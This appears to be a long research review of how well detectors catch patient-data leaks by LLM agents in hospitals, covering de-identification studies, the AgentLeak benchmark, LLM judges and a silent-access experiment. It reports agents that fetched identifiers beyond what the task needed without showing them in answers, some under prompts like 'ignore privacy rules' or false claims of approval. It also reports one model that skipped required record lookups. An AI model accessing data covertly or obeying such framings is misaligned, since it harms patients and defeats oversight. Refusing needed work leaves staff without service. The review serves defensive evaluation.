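*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompted language models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Burkin tested combinations of detectors on 1,307 intensive-care nursing notes from another hospital, using Gemma 4, a language model that runs on a single graphics card.

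| Notes | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cancer | Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Children's cancer | OpenMed, a token labeler | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Children's cancer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Nursing | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% |
| Nursing | Gemma 4 with patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Nursing | Gemma 4 with patterns and a token labeler | 98.9% | 54.3% |

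Pattern matching has high precision but misses much of what a good classifier finds. In Burkin's development tests on similar nursing notes, patterns alone found only 26% of the identifiers, and adding them to the language model did not measurably change recall. Patterns are still useful for their speed, taking 0.2 milliseconds per document in Dobrovolskyi's test, compared with 4.4 seconds for the fine-tuned model.

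The newest recall figures are only a little higher than Azure's in the Oxford study, and the difference isn't a direct measure of progress because the notes were different. The figures are also averages over categories of very different sizes, with dates making up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes. Sonnet 4.6's recall was about 55% on the category that includes pager codes and other unusual identifiers.

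Annotators' errors also affect the scores. The models in Texas flagged 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked, which at first counted as false positives. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers, mostly local names for buildings, operating rooms and hospitals. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the annotations for the ten notes with the most disagreement. Sonnet 4.6's output hadn't changed, but its recall on those notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7% because it had also missed many of the newly marked terms. The drop would be smaller across all 100 notes, since these ten were chosen for their disagreements. Even so, published recall measures only the share of identifiers marked by people that the software also finds.

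Burkin had the model check its own findings on the development notes to cut false alarms. Precision rose by 3.3 percentage points, but recall fell by 24.6 points because the model rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. Checking helped only when the language model reviewed another detector's findings and could not reject places or organizations.

### Other departments and other hospitals

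In *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared rules with a classifier at a Korean university hospital. They wrote 51 regular expressions for the hospital's radiology reports, including phrases such as "confirmed by" that usually come before a doctor's name. They then used these rules to label 32,000 reports and fine-tuned a Korean version of BERT, a small language model, on the labeled reports. On new radiology reports, the rules found 83% of person names and the classifier found 93%. The classifier did better even though it had learned from the rules' output, apparently because it picked up context that the rules ignored. But the test contained only 30 names, so the classifier found only about three more than the rules did.

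The results from other departments are more informative. On notes from neurology, rehabilitation and endoscopy, recall on names fell to 45% for the rules and 55% for the classifier. After An and colleagues corrected some training labels and added 179 notes from outside radiology, the classifier's recall rose to 93%. This test was also small (12 notes and 27 names), but the change is too large to dismiss.

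A move to another hospital has a similar effect. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, took a small classifier trained on Stanford notes and ran it on notes from a different institution. Overall recall fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The losses were largest for identifiers with local forms:

| Identifier | Recall at Stanford | Recall at the other institution |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital name | 0.79 | 0.39 |
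| Phone number | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Record or other ID number | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Patient name | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Date | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Precision barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.87. A security team sees false alarms but rarely sees misses, so a classifier that has lost a tenth of its recall at a new hospital could seem to the team to be working normally.

Prompted models are easier to adapt. Palacios and colleagues found that 61 of Sonnet 4.6's 211 misses were local identifiers, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When they added four types of local identifier to the prompt, the 61 misses fell to 13. They had found those types by studying errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. A hospital can still adapt a prompt this way using a sample of its own notes, and probably should before trusting any published score.

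### From redaction to alarms

As in the earlier example of a letter with ten identifiers, redaction requires finding all of them and an alarm requires finding only one. The table adds shorter texts, again assuming 95% recall and that the detector finds each identifier independently:

| Identifiers in the text | Finds all of them | Finds none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 1 in 400 |
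| 5 | 77% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 60% | 1 in 10 trillion |

A detector that is unfit for preparing research data can therefore be excellent at flagging leaks of whole charts. It is much weaker on the short messages that agents often write. "Ms. Reyes's depression is under control" contains only one identifier, so a detector with 95% recall would miss one such message in 20.

Independence is a strong assumption, which a study from Bordeaux partly tests. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model small enough to run on a good personal computer, on notes that nurses write when patients arrive at the emergency department. The model had to return each note with the identifiers blanked out, or just the word "ANONYMOUS" if there were none. Of the 3,000 test notes, 935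 contained identifiers. The model found 96.25% of the 1,919 identifiers in those notes.

If the model's misses were independent and each note had about two identifiers, it would fully redact about 92.5% of the 935 notes. It fully redacted 93.3%.

The same assumption of independence predicts alarms poorly when applied to the average note. The chance of missing both identifiers in a two-identifier note would be 0.0375², or about 1 in 700, but the model returned "ANONYMOUS" for 29 of the 935 notes, or 1 in 32. The likely reason is that many notes had only one identifier. The model missed about 72 identifiers in 63 notes, 34 of which it didn't call anonymous. Those 34 notes account for at least 34 of the misses, which leaves at most 38 for the other 29 notes, so at least 20 of the 29 must have contained a single identifier. The Bordeaux figures are compatible with independence, but they show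 that an alarm's miss rate depends on how many texts have just one identifier, which is hard to infer from the average length of a text.

Other evidence shows that misses do cluster. When the expert in Texas confirmed 22 local terms as identifiers, those terms accounted for 227 new marks in ten notes, or about ten marks per term. A model that doesn't recognize "TCH" will tend to miss it every time. Burkin's software makes hits cluster too, because it searches the whole note for each item the model lists.

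In the extreme case, all ten identifiers in a note are the same unusual surname, and the detector catches either all of them or none. It then redacts the note completely 95% of the time, compared with 60% if detections were independent, and raises no alarm 5% of the time, compared with almost never. Real notes fall between these two cases, so assuming independence underestimates how often the detector redacts a note completely and overestimates how often it raises an alarm.

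When a message identifies someone only by name, recall on patient names is a better guide than overall recall. Based on the Stanford figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash would miss 5% of such messages and the small model would miss 12%. At the other institution, the small model would miss 21%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the scoring counted a name as missed if the model found less than 80% of its characters or mistook a patient's name for a doctor's, even though either error would still set off an alarm.

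Burkin also ran detectors on 1,051 short clinical search queries, which are the closest thing in these studies to an agent's messages. The combination of Gemma 4, patterns and a token labeler found 99.7% of the identifiers, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 70%. The top score warrants caution because GPT-4o wrote the queries, several different tools scored above 99%, and Burkin consulted the queries throughout development.

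When a system raises an alarm at the first mark, a single wrong mark can cause a false alarm. At 54% precision, Burkin's most sensitive combination made roughly 740 wrong marks in 1,307 nursing notes, more than one for every two notes. Without the token labeler, it made about 170. A hospital that blocks a message at the first mark can tolerate far fewer errors than a research team, for whom an error means a few needlessly deleted words.

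### Tool calls and structured records

All these tests used prose. An agent's request to an insurer may consist of a field called "member_id", a number and a code for the type of visit. It has none of the context words, such as "Mr." or "seen by", that a token labeler trained on sentences can use. The field name might help the labeler more than any sentence would, or it might not help at all, and none of these studies tested this. Burkin's toolkit includes functions for structured records, but the evaluation covered only free text.

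The record system can supply the patient's real details, which the notes alone can't. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that search each document for the name of the patient it concerns. One, at a London mental health trust, reached 98% precision and recall, and the other, in Australia, removed every patient name in its test. However, when Palacios and colleagues gave an older Stanford tool the patients' details for 49 notes, its recall hardly changed.

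This approach could suit agents well because a check on tool calls can identify which record the agent has just opened. The check could then search outgoing text for only that patient's names. This would avoid most of the chance matches that make names poor primary fields in exact-data fingerprinting, but it would still miss nicknames, misspellings and descriptions of the patient.

Speed is also a constraint. Gemma 4 took 0.4 seconds per nursing note and 7.5 seconds per discharge summary on Burkin's workstation. If an agent makes 50 short calls in a task and each must wait for the detector, the checks add about 20 seconds. Checking a long chart at every step would add several minutes.

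### Patients recognizable without an identifier

Suppose an agent's message describes a woman born in 1961 with a rare disease, in a metropolitan area of 500,000 people. If half the residents are women, one in 80 was born that year and one in 2,000 has the disease, the expected number of people who fit is

500,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1.6

Each fact alone fits hundreds or thousands of residents, but together they fit only one or two. This calculation assumes the facts are unrelated, which is rarely exactly true. Adding the hospital or the month of treatment would usually identify the patient.

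The detectors in these tests are meant to flag items like those on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, not such facts. Burkin's software deliberately ignores a year on its own and any age under 90, and flagging "born in 1961" would lower its precision score. A detector with perfect recall on a benchmark would therefore still miss this kind of leak. To catch it, a detector has to assess what the whole message reveals, as an LLM judge is meant to do.

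Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital discharge data in which details from news stories were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records, even though the data contained no names or addresses. Free text can be even more revealing. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator. They also explain that nobody can put a general number on the risk, because a note may contain any number of facts, and nobody knows which until someone reads it or software extracts them. In a table, an analyst can count how many people share each combination of values.

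Ford and colleagues nevertheless consider the risk very low for de-identified notes that researchers use inside a secure system. They treat it as the product of the probabilities that an identifier remains, that an attacker recognizes it, and that the attacker can access the text. They also cite a review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none on clinical text. In the one attack on data that met a recognized de-identification standard, the success rate was 0.013%.

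That reassurance depends heavily on the third probability, which is close to zero in a locked research system and 1 for a message an agent has already sent. The recipient may also know the patient, as Ms. Reyes's employer does.

Ford and colleagues describe a study of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. The study found that a patient is easier to identify from several records than from one. An agent could likewise identify a patient through indirect facts, such as an age, a clinic and a date spread over three messages.

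## Detectors tested on agents' messages

Researchers test classifiers on clinical notes written by doctors and nurses. Agents write different kinds of text, such as briefings for other agents, one-sentence summaries of charts, and tool calls containing fields pasted from a record. Several studies from 2026 tested detectors on text written by language models. Most of these studies are small and few use health data, but the detectors they tested include LLM judges, which should in principle recognize a protected fact in any wording.

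### The AgentLeak benchmark

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios for their benchmark, 250 about healthcare work such as scheduling, insurance claims and lab results, and the rest about finance, law and corporate work. They ran every scenario on five models, which were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mistral Large. Each run included the task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a second agent. After dropping 21 incomplete runs, they had 4,979 traces, or full records of a run.

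The private data in the scenarios takes three forms. In Ms. Reyes's chart, they might look like this:

- a canary, which is a unique fake value planted in a record so that its later appearance proves where the data went
- a fake identifier in a valid format, such as a Social Security number that satisfies the structural rules
- a fact in ordinary language, such as her past treatment for depression

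The detector has a tier for each form. The first tier searches for the canaries. The second looks for text in set formats, such as Social Security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes, and also uses software that recognizes names. The third is an LLM judge, by default Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. The table shows the tiers' results on 1,000 test passages.

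| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries only | 8.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Canaries and patterns | 18.0% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| LLM judge only | 92.6% | 94.1% | 6.2% |
| All three tiers | 93.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

On these figures, searching for written forms misses four leaks in five, and the judge misses about one in 14. The precision figures imply that about half of the passages were leaks, so adding the other tiers to the judge raises recall by only 0.8 points, or roughly four more leaks out of 500. Precision will be lower in a hospital, where leaks are a much smaller share of messages.

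### Which channels leaked

In the healthcare scenarios, messages between agents leaked in 87.1% of traces and final answers in 24.7%. In 62.4% of traces, a message or the shared memory leaked but the final answer did not. An audit of only the final answers would have missed about 72% of the traces with a leak.

Across all four fields, messages leaked in 68.8% of traces, shared memory in 46.7% and final answers in 27.2%. In 41.7% of traces, only an internal channel leaked. An output audit would therefore miss about 60% of the traces that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the share of violations missed as 41.7%, which understates it because they divide by all traces, including clean ones.

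Leak rates varied widely by model. Messages between agents leaked data in 28.1% of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Agents overshared even without an attack, and attacks made almost no difference to the leak rate. Messages leaked data in 69.3% of traces without an adversary, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one.

The researchers also checked tool calls and logs, on a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent outside tools more data than the task needed in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and leaks in the logs were even more common. Tool calls are more worrying for a hospital because they can take data out of the organization.

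### Filtering answers and filtering messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues then tried several defenses on scenarios without attacks, chosen because the tasks make disclosure likely. An output sanitizer, which cleans the final answer before the user gets it, reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1%. Leaks through messages and memory stayed at 31% because the sanitizer doesn't process those channels. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced leaks in final answers to 19%, but leaks through messages and memory only to 29%.

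They also built a prototype interceptor that applies the same kind of redaction to messages and memory, masking any private field the recipient isn't allowed to have. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, so about one in 17 tasks that would have succeeded now failed. Most of the new failures were in tasks where one agent legitimately needed the other's data. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks under a stricter rule against sharing any sensitive data.

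Losing one task in 17 may be acceptable for insurance paperwork, and El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that regulated industries would probably accept it. But the interceptor had both the private values and a list of which fields each channel could carry in that scenario. A hospital has the values in its patient table, but it has such a list only for tasks that somebody has specified in advance. The 2.4% is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast. An interceptor on messages also would not prevent silent access, because the agent has already read the chart by the time it writes a message.

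### How far to trust the detector scores

Judges had a recall of 93%, compared with 18% for pattern matching, but this gap does not settle which method is better because the lower figure is due more to the test passages than to pattern matching itself.

A search for canaries finds every leak that contains a canary and no others, so its recall equals the share of leaks that contain one. If half of the leaks had contained canaries, the same search would have had a recall of 50%. El Yagoubi and colleagues credit each leak to the first tier that catches it, and they credit 8% of leaks to the canary tier, 10% to the patterns and 82% to the judge. The recall figures of 8% and 18% are therefore the canary share and the sum of the canary and pattern shares.

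The paper's figure of 82% for the share of leaks that are "semantic" (reworded rather than quoted) appears to rest on few cases. Its counts for the three tiers are 18, 24 and 184, or 226 in all, but about 3,400 traces contained a leak, so only a small part of the leaks seems to have been classified.

The interceptor's removal of 92% of internal leaks also fits poorly with 82% of leaks being paraphrases, because masking known values shouldn't catch most paraphrases. Either the interceptor also recognized rewordings, or most leaks in those 120 scenarios were close to verbatim. The same question applies to the output sanitizer.

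The 18% is not an estimate for DLP as a whole either, because no tier used exact-data fingerprinting. A detector given the scenario's names and record numbers would presumably have found more leaks than one given only their formats, although it too would have missed "treated for diabetes".

The false-positive rates are also puzzling. If the full detector raises an alarm whenever any tier does, it must raise every false alarm that the judge raises, so its rate can't be 4.8% when the judge's is 6.2%. Elsewhere El Yagoubi and colleagues give 4.8% as the rate for the judge alone. One of the figures may be in the wrong row, or the tiers may combine by some other rule. The difference is small, but a hospital that relied on the lower figure might expect about a quarter fewer false alarms than it would get.

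A more basic problem is that the researchers showed the judge only a passage and a masked scenario label, withholding the protected values to avoid spreading private data further. The judge could assess whether a passage looked like a disclosure, but it's hard to see how it could determine that the insurer is allowed to have Ms. Reyes's member number but not her diagnosis. Nearly every message in a clinic looks private, so a judge that isn't given the task's permissions would probably do worse there.

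The channel results have their own complications:

- Much of the leakage is oversharing between agents of the same organization, and El Yagoubi and colleagues are open about the fact that no outsider need have obtained the data.
- They define an internal leak in two ways. In most places a recipient may have the fields its task needs, but one definition treats all private data as unauthorized in internal channels. Under the second, a second agent that receives only Ms. Reyes's name would count as a leak.
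- In a separate test of four software frameworks for building agents, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of attack-free runs. The researchers attribute the higher rate in the main results to attacks, but the main results show 69.3% without any attack. The choice of scenarios probably matters more.
- All five models date from 2024, as does the judge. Newer agents may share less. They may also reword more, which would make their leaks harder for pattern matching to find.

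A domain expert reviewed 100 of the leaks the detector had flagged and agreed with 94. The six disputed cases involved ambiguous paraphrases of medical terms. This is good evidence that the detector's alarms were mostly correct, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the detector missed.

### Why another study found that exact matching works

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, reached nearly the opposite result. They built four test systems in which an agent draws on private material and an attacker tries to extract it through whatever the agent displays. Two of the systems use stored memories, and one of these is adapted from an agent that writes code to query electronic health records. The third system retrieves documents, and the fourth passes data through tools.

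Of 200 outputs labeled by hand, 100 contained no leak, 88 contained a private item that exact matching could find, and 12 were partial disclosures that were useful to an attacker but had no exact match. All 88 exact matches were fully informative. Exact matching therefore had a recall of 88%, compared with 18% for canaries and patterns in *AgentLeak*.

The two results are easier to reconcile if recall is split into two parts. Let *c* be the share of leaks that copy the source text. Then

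recall = *c* × (recall on copied leaks) + (1 − *c*) × (recall on reworded leaks)

Exact matching finds nearly all copied text but almost no reworded text, because changing the words changes the hashes. Its recall is therefore roughly *c*, the share of leaks that are copied, which depends more on the agent and the task than on the detector.

Huang and colleagues' prompts made *c* large because many of them asked for the private material "verbatim", "exact" or as raw data, so the models copied it. The agents in *AgentLeak* were doing office work, and they described a patient's condition in whatever words suited the message. The matching software also differed, in that Huang and colleagues compared outputs with the actual stored items, while El Yagoubi and colleagues' second tier could check only formats.

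The prompts also caused most of the leaks. When Huang and colleagues removed the requests for private material from their tests of tools, leaks appeared in at most 6.7% of attempts, and several models leaked nothing. Their 88% figure therefore applies to deliberate extraction by an attacker who wants a faithful copy and doesn't try to avoid a detector. Leaks of this kind are easier to catch than accidental ones, although deliberate leaks are usually harder.

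A hospital can't take *c* from either study, because *c* depends on what the agent does. An agent that forwards referral letters will mostly copy text, while one that explains test results to patients will mostly reword it. The hospital could estimate its own *c* by having someone label a few hundred of its agents' messages, and that estimate would be a better guide to the likely recall of its fingerprints than any published benchmark.

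### What summaries keep and what they lose

Agents often summarize what they pass on because the next agent can take in only a limited amount of text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied what happens to private facts in these summaries. Suppose the first agent has this note: "Ms. Reyes needs a morning visit. Her depression treatment is for the cardiologist only." A summary might read "Reyes, morning visit, past depression treatment." This keeps the fact but drops the restriction on who may receive it, which the next agent cannot recover.

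Wang and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios of this kind, four of them about medical administration. When they limited the summary to 25 words, it kept 97% to nearly 100% of the facts needed for the task, depending on the model. Restrictions scored only 56% to 69% on the same scale, which gives partial credit for weakened wording, and between a quarter and two-fifths of them disappeared entirely. The original notes averaged 29 words, so the models had to cut very little, and they cut mainly restrictions. Real charts are thousands of times longer, but this test doesn't show whether the loss grows in proportion.

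The wording of a restriction also affected what the next agent disclosed. The researchers passed on a private fact with restrictions of varying strength. They counted leaks by exact matching against a list of forbidden phrases and their known variants, and separately with an LLM judge. The table combines results from three models, with 144 outputs in each row.

| Restriction passed on with the fact | Leaks by exact matching | Leaks by LLM judge |
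|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 143 |
| Vague ("use discretion") | 77 | 111 |
| Polite request not to disclose | 13 | 17 |
| Explicit statement that the fact is confidential | 7 | 15 |
| Direct order not to disclose it | 5 | 5 |

Overall, exact matching counted about three-quarters as many leaks as the judge. The researchers built their phrase list by reading 144 outputs from similar tests and noting how the models phrased each secret. A hospital would have to guess the phrasings in advance, so it could expect its list to find a smaller share of leaks.

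They then tested redaction by removing every listed phrase from the handoffs before the next agent received them. Exact matches in the outputs fell to zero out of 288 for each of two models, but the judge still flagged 31 outputs (11%) from one model and 39 (14%) from the other. An agent that never receives the word "depression" can still write about "a past mental health issue" if the handoff hints at one.

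Two annotators from outside the research team checked 130 of the redacted outputs for these remaining leaks. Both flagged the same 10, but they disagreed about another 27. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how much a hint must reveal to count as a leak. A hospital that buys an LLM judge will have to set that threshold itself, preferably with its privacy office and before the judge starts raising alarms.

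Labeling each fact with a correct list of who could receive it worked better than either filter. With these labels, two models leaked in none of their 48 outputs each. When 10% of the labels were wrong, each model leaked in 4 of 48, and when 30% were wrong, one leaked in 11 and the other in 15. The result shows that correct permissions help, but the labels came from the researchers' own answer key, so it doesn't show that software can produce them.

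Identifiers can also survive in summaries that should contain none. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations by topic, and had software summarize each group by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups that contained a planted string, 50 had a summary that disclosed at least one. Together, the summaries disclosed only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances, or about one each. For a privacy officer, the share of summaries that leaked matters more than the share of instances disclosed, because each exposed person is a leak.

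Redaction, combined with a rule against publishing summaries of fewer than 25 conversations, reduced this leakage to zero. This was almost inevitable because the redaction patterns included the form of the planted strings. The software also copied text instead of composing it, so the test doesn't show what a language model would keep. In an example from *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (2024), GPT-4o left some identifiers in a summary of a clinical text even though it had been asked for a private version.

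If an identifier remains in a summary, pattern matching and exact-data fingerprinting may find it more easily there than in the full chart, because there is less surrounding text to cause false matches. Finding a reworded diagnosis still requires a detector that works on meaning.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Wang and colleagues' judge had the best scores of any in these studies. In one set of outputs that the researchers had checked by hand, it found 97.8% of the leaks by GPT-5-mini and 94.9% of those by DeepSeek-R1-32B, with precision above 97%. The set contained only about 50 outputs per model, so the judge missed one or two leaks for each. Most of the outputs were leaks, so the judge had few chances to raise a false alarm. When the researchers used the judge on the redacted outputs, it flagged too many general mentions of sensitive topics, so they gave the human reviews more weight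 there.

In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants in conversations with several participants, a judge and a human evaluator agreed on 94% to 96% of 103 samples, depending on which model wrote them.

But one judge's high score doesn't mean that another will do well. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on what should be an easier task, which was to find personal details that models had repeated word for word in their step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning often ends up in logs.

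| Detector | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Simple word-based classifier | 32% |
| Rules | 41% |
| LLM judge (o4-mini) | 49% |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items | 56% |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus) | 85% |

The rules had no pattern for four of the eleven types of detail (name, sex, job title and company), which explains part of their low recall. More surprisingly, the weaker judge missed half of the repeated details and did worse than GLiNER2, a model with only 205 million parameters. In *AgentLeak*, by contrast, a judge with 7 billion parameters found 93% of leaks that were mostly paraphrases. The two tests used different prompts, data and definitions of a leak, any of which may matter as much as the choice of model.

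The judge's performance also depends on which model wrote the text it is checking. Ahrend and colleagues scored the detectors with a version of F1 that gives more weight to high-risk details such as Social Security numbers. The Claude Opus judge scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning put the details into altered contexts. GLiNER2 was more consistent, and its lowest score was 0.619. A hospital that replaces the model behind its agents should therefore test its judge again, even if the judge is unchanged.

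General safety classifiers are a poor substitute for a judge with instructions about privacy. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, LlamaGuard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on sensitive content without a fixed format, such as a person's religious beliefs or claims that would damage a reputation. The classifiers' average F1 scores were 0.01 and 0.17. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that an earlier LlamaGuard reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 6%. These results don't contradict each other, because the first test used answers to general questions, not private records. But they do mean that a product's name doesn't indicate whether it will recognize a diagnosis written in plain language.

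A judge also creates a new channel for leaks, because it has to read the patient's data to assess it. A hospital that uses an outside company's model as a judge sends that company every message it checks. Ahrend and colleagues found during development that their judge tended to repeat material and write long replies, which could have caused further leaks. They fixed this with a short prompt and a strict output format. A small local judge that can answer only "leak" or "no leak" avoids most of the problem. It would still process text that an attacker may have influenced, and Ahrend and colleagues warn that attackers can target a judge's prompt.

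### Encoded and disguised data

There is the least evidence for data that an agent has encoded or written in a different form. Two of the 32 attack classes in *AgentLeak* involve evasion, including encoding. El Yagoubi and colleagues counted these attacks in their totals but didn't score them separately, so recall on encoded text may be much lower than the 93% their full detector achieved overall.

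The closest measurement comes from outside healthcare. *PerceptFence* (2026), a study of AI assistants that can view a user's screen, compared two ways of finding numeric identifiers disguised by spacing and look-alike characters. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, had a recall of 18.3%, while software that normalized the spacing before matching had a recall of 82.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to normalization, since Presidio is built to find numeric identifiers. They didn't report precision, partly because their harmless examples were too easy. Precision matters here because looser normalization also creates false matches.

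Noisy, informal writing can disguise personal data without anyone intending it. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared different approaches to detecting personal data and found that all of them did significantly worse on such text than their benchmark scores suggest. The approaches failed on different things, which is a reason to run more than one.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) puts synthetic identifiers into medical and legal documents and gives models tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing the documents. It scores whether the model withholds the identifiers, not whether a detector finds them afterwards.

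A method's design is still a better guide than any test to whether it will catch encoded patient data. Pattern matching and fingerprinting will miss such data unless the software decodes it first. A capable judge model may recognize some common encodings, but a 7-billion-parameter model chosen for its low cost may not. A hospital can check its own detector cheaply by putting made-up patient records into the formats its tools produce, such as email attachments, web requests and compressed files, and counting how many the detector flags.

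## Experiments on what agents read and where data came from

Silent access doesn't show in an agent's answers, so researchers have to record what the agent retrieves to measure it. Several groups did this in 2026, using made-up data so that they knew what each agent needed and what it got. Others tracked data from its source record to the point where an agent tried to send it.

### How the silent-access study worked

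Lee and colleagues created records for 100 imaginary patients with an open-source simulator and replaced every identifier with a canary in the same format. The agent had three tools. One returned ten identifiers, including the patient's name, date of birth, Social Security number and address. The other two returned clinical information and lab results with the identifiers and dates removed.

Five of the nine tasks were clinical questions, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, that an agent can answer without knowing who the patient is. The agent did not need to call the identifier tool for these. In the other four, such as looking up a record number, the agent had to return an identifier, so the call was necessary.

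The researchers gave the agent one of four policies:

- an instruction to gather everything with every tool before answering
- no policy
- an instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary
- an institutional policy, modeled on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, that named the identifier tool as restricted

They also framed each request in up to seven ways. One was a plain request. In the others, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to pull the full record first, or falsely claimed that every tool call had approval.

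The clinical questions used all seven framings, which gives 100 patients × 5 tasks × 7 framings × 4 policies = 14,000 trials. The lookups used five framings, which adds 8,000 trials. Three models ran all 22,000 trials five times with different wordings, and two models ran them once, for a total of 17 × 22,000 = 374,000 trials.

Each trial had two phases. The model first chose its tools and received the results. It then wrote an answer from those results, with the tools switched off. Suppose that in *N* trials of the clinical questions, the agent fetched identifiers and left them all out of its answer *a* times, and fetched them and included at least one *b* times. Then

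tool invocation rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*

silent access rate = *a* / *N*

For example, Qwen3.6-Plus had 3,500 trials of the clinical questions under the strictest policy, in the original wording. It silently accessed identifiers in 216 of them, a silent access rate of 6.2%. Its tool invocation rate was 6.7%, or about 233 trials, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed about 93% of the fetches.

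### Which models fetched identifiers

The table shows silent access under the strictest policy, with 3,500 trials per model and 500 per framing.

| Model | All framings | "Ignore privacy rules" | "Pull the full record first" | False claim of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 216 | 25 | 0 | 191 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 17 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 39 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
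| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three models that fetched identifiers, 48% to 93% of the fetches left no trace in the answer. These percentages are upper bounds, because the researchers searched for the exact canaries and would have missed any identifier the agent had reworded.

No model silently accessed identifiers after a plain request under either of the two stricter policies. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of framings, which the researchers weighted equally. Qwen3.6-Plus silently accessed identifiers in 38% of trials with a false claim of approval. If one request in 1,000 at a hospital contained such a claim, that would add about 0.04 percentage points to the hospital's rate. But if the hospital's standard prompt contained similar words, the rate could be close to 38%.

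That second case is quite plausible. When the policy told agents to gather everything first, the same three models called the identifier tool in 14% to 97% of trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21%. Lee and colleagues treat this policy as adversarial, but a developer who wanted thorough answers might well write a similar one. A hospital should probably check its own prompts for such instructions before worrying about dishonest users.

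GPT-5.5 called the tool in 0.5% of trials with no policy and in none under the two stricter policies. Claude Opus 4.8 never called it for a clinical question under any policy. But when the policy was to access identifiers only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the fetches that the lookups required (about 308 of 2,000). In a clinic, staff would have to do those lookups themselves. A test that counted only unnecessary fetches would miss this failure, and would give a perfect score even to an agent that never opened a record.

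The zeros are also weaker evidence than 14,000 trials might suggest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran only with the original wording. Their trials covered 140 combinations of task, framing and policy, each repeated for 100 patients. Results varied little from patient to patient, so the repetition adds less evidence than 140 new combinations would.

Fetching identifiers did not clearly improve the agents' answers. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on a four-point scale without being told which agents had fetched identifiers, and each of the three models had a slightly lower average score when it had fetched them. A second model's scores agreed only moderately with GPT-5.4's, so fetching identifiers may still help slightly.

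Identifiers are harder to separate from clinical information in real records than in these. A clinical note often contains the patient's name, so an agent that opens it for a kidney result also gets the name. The study also doesn't test the reverse case, where an agent needs identifiers but not clinical information. For example, an agent booking Ms. Reyes's visit needs her identifiers but not the notes on her depression. *AgentCIScope* reports that agents protect explicit identifiers, such as card numbers, far better than contextual information, such as personal preferences. That result concerns disclosure, but agents may also be less careful about reading a diagnosis than about reading an identifier.

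### Checking a call before it runs

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a check could stop unnecessary tool calls before they returned anything. They ran three checks on the same 5,188 calls, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these calls, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were required.

| Check | Unnecessary calls allowed | Required calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
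| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 12 (0.885%) | 48 (1.253%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.574%) |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a check, the silent access rate in these trials was 3.72%. DeepSeek's check on itself reduced it to about 0.02%, and the other two reduced it to zero.

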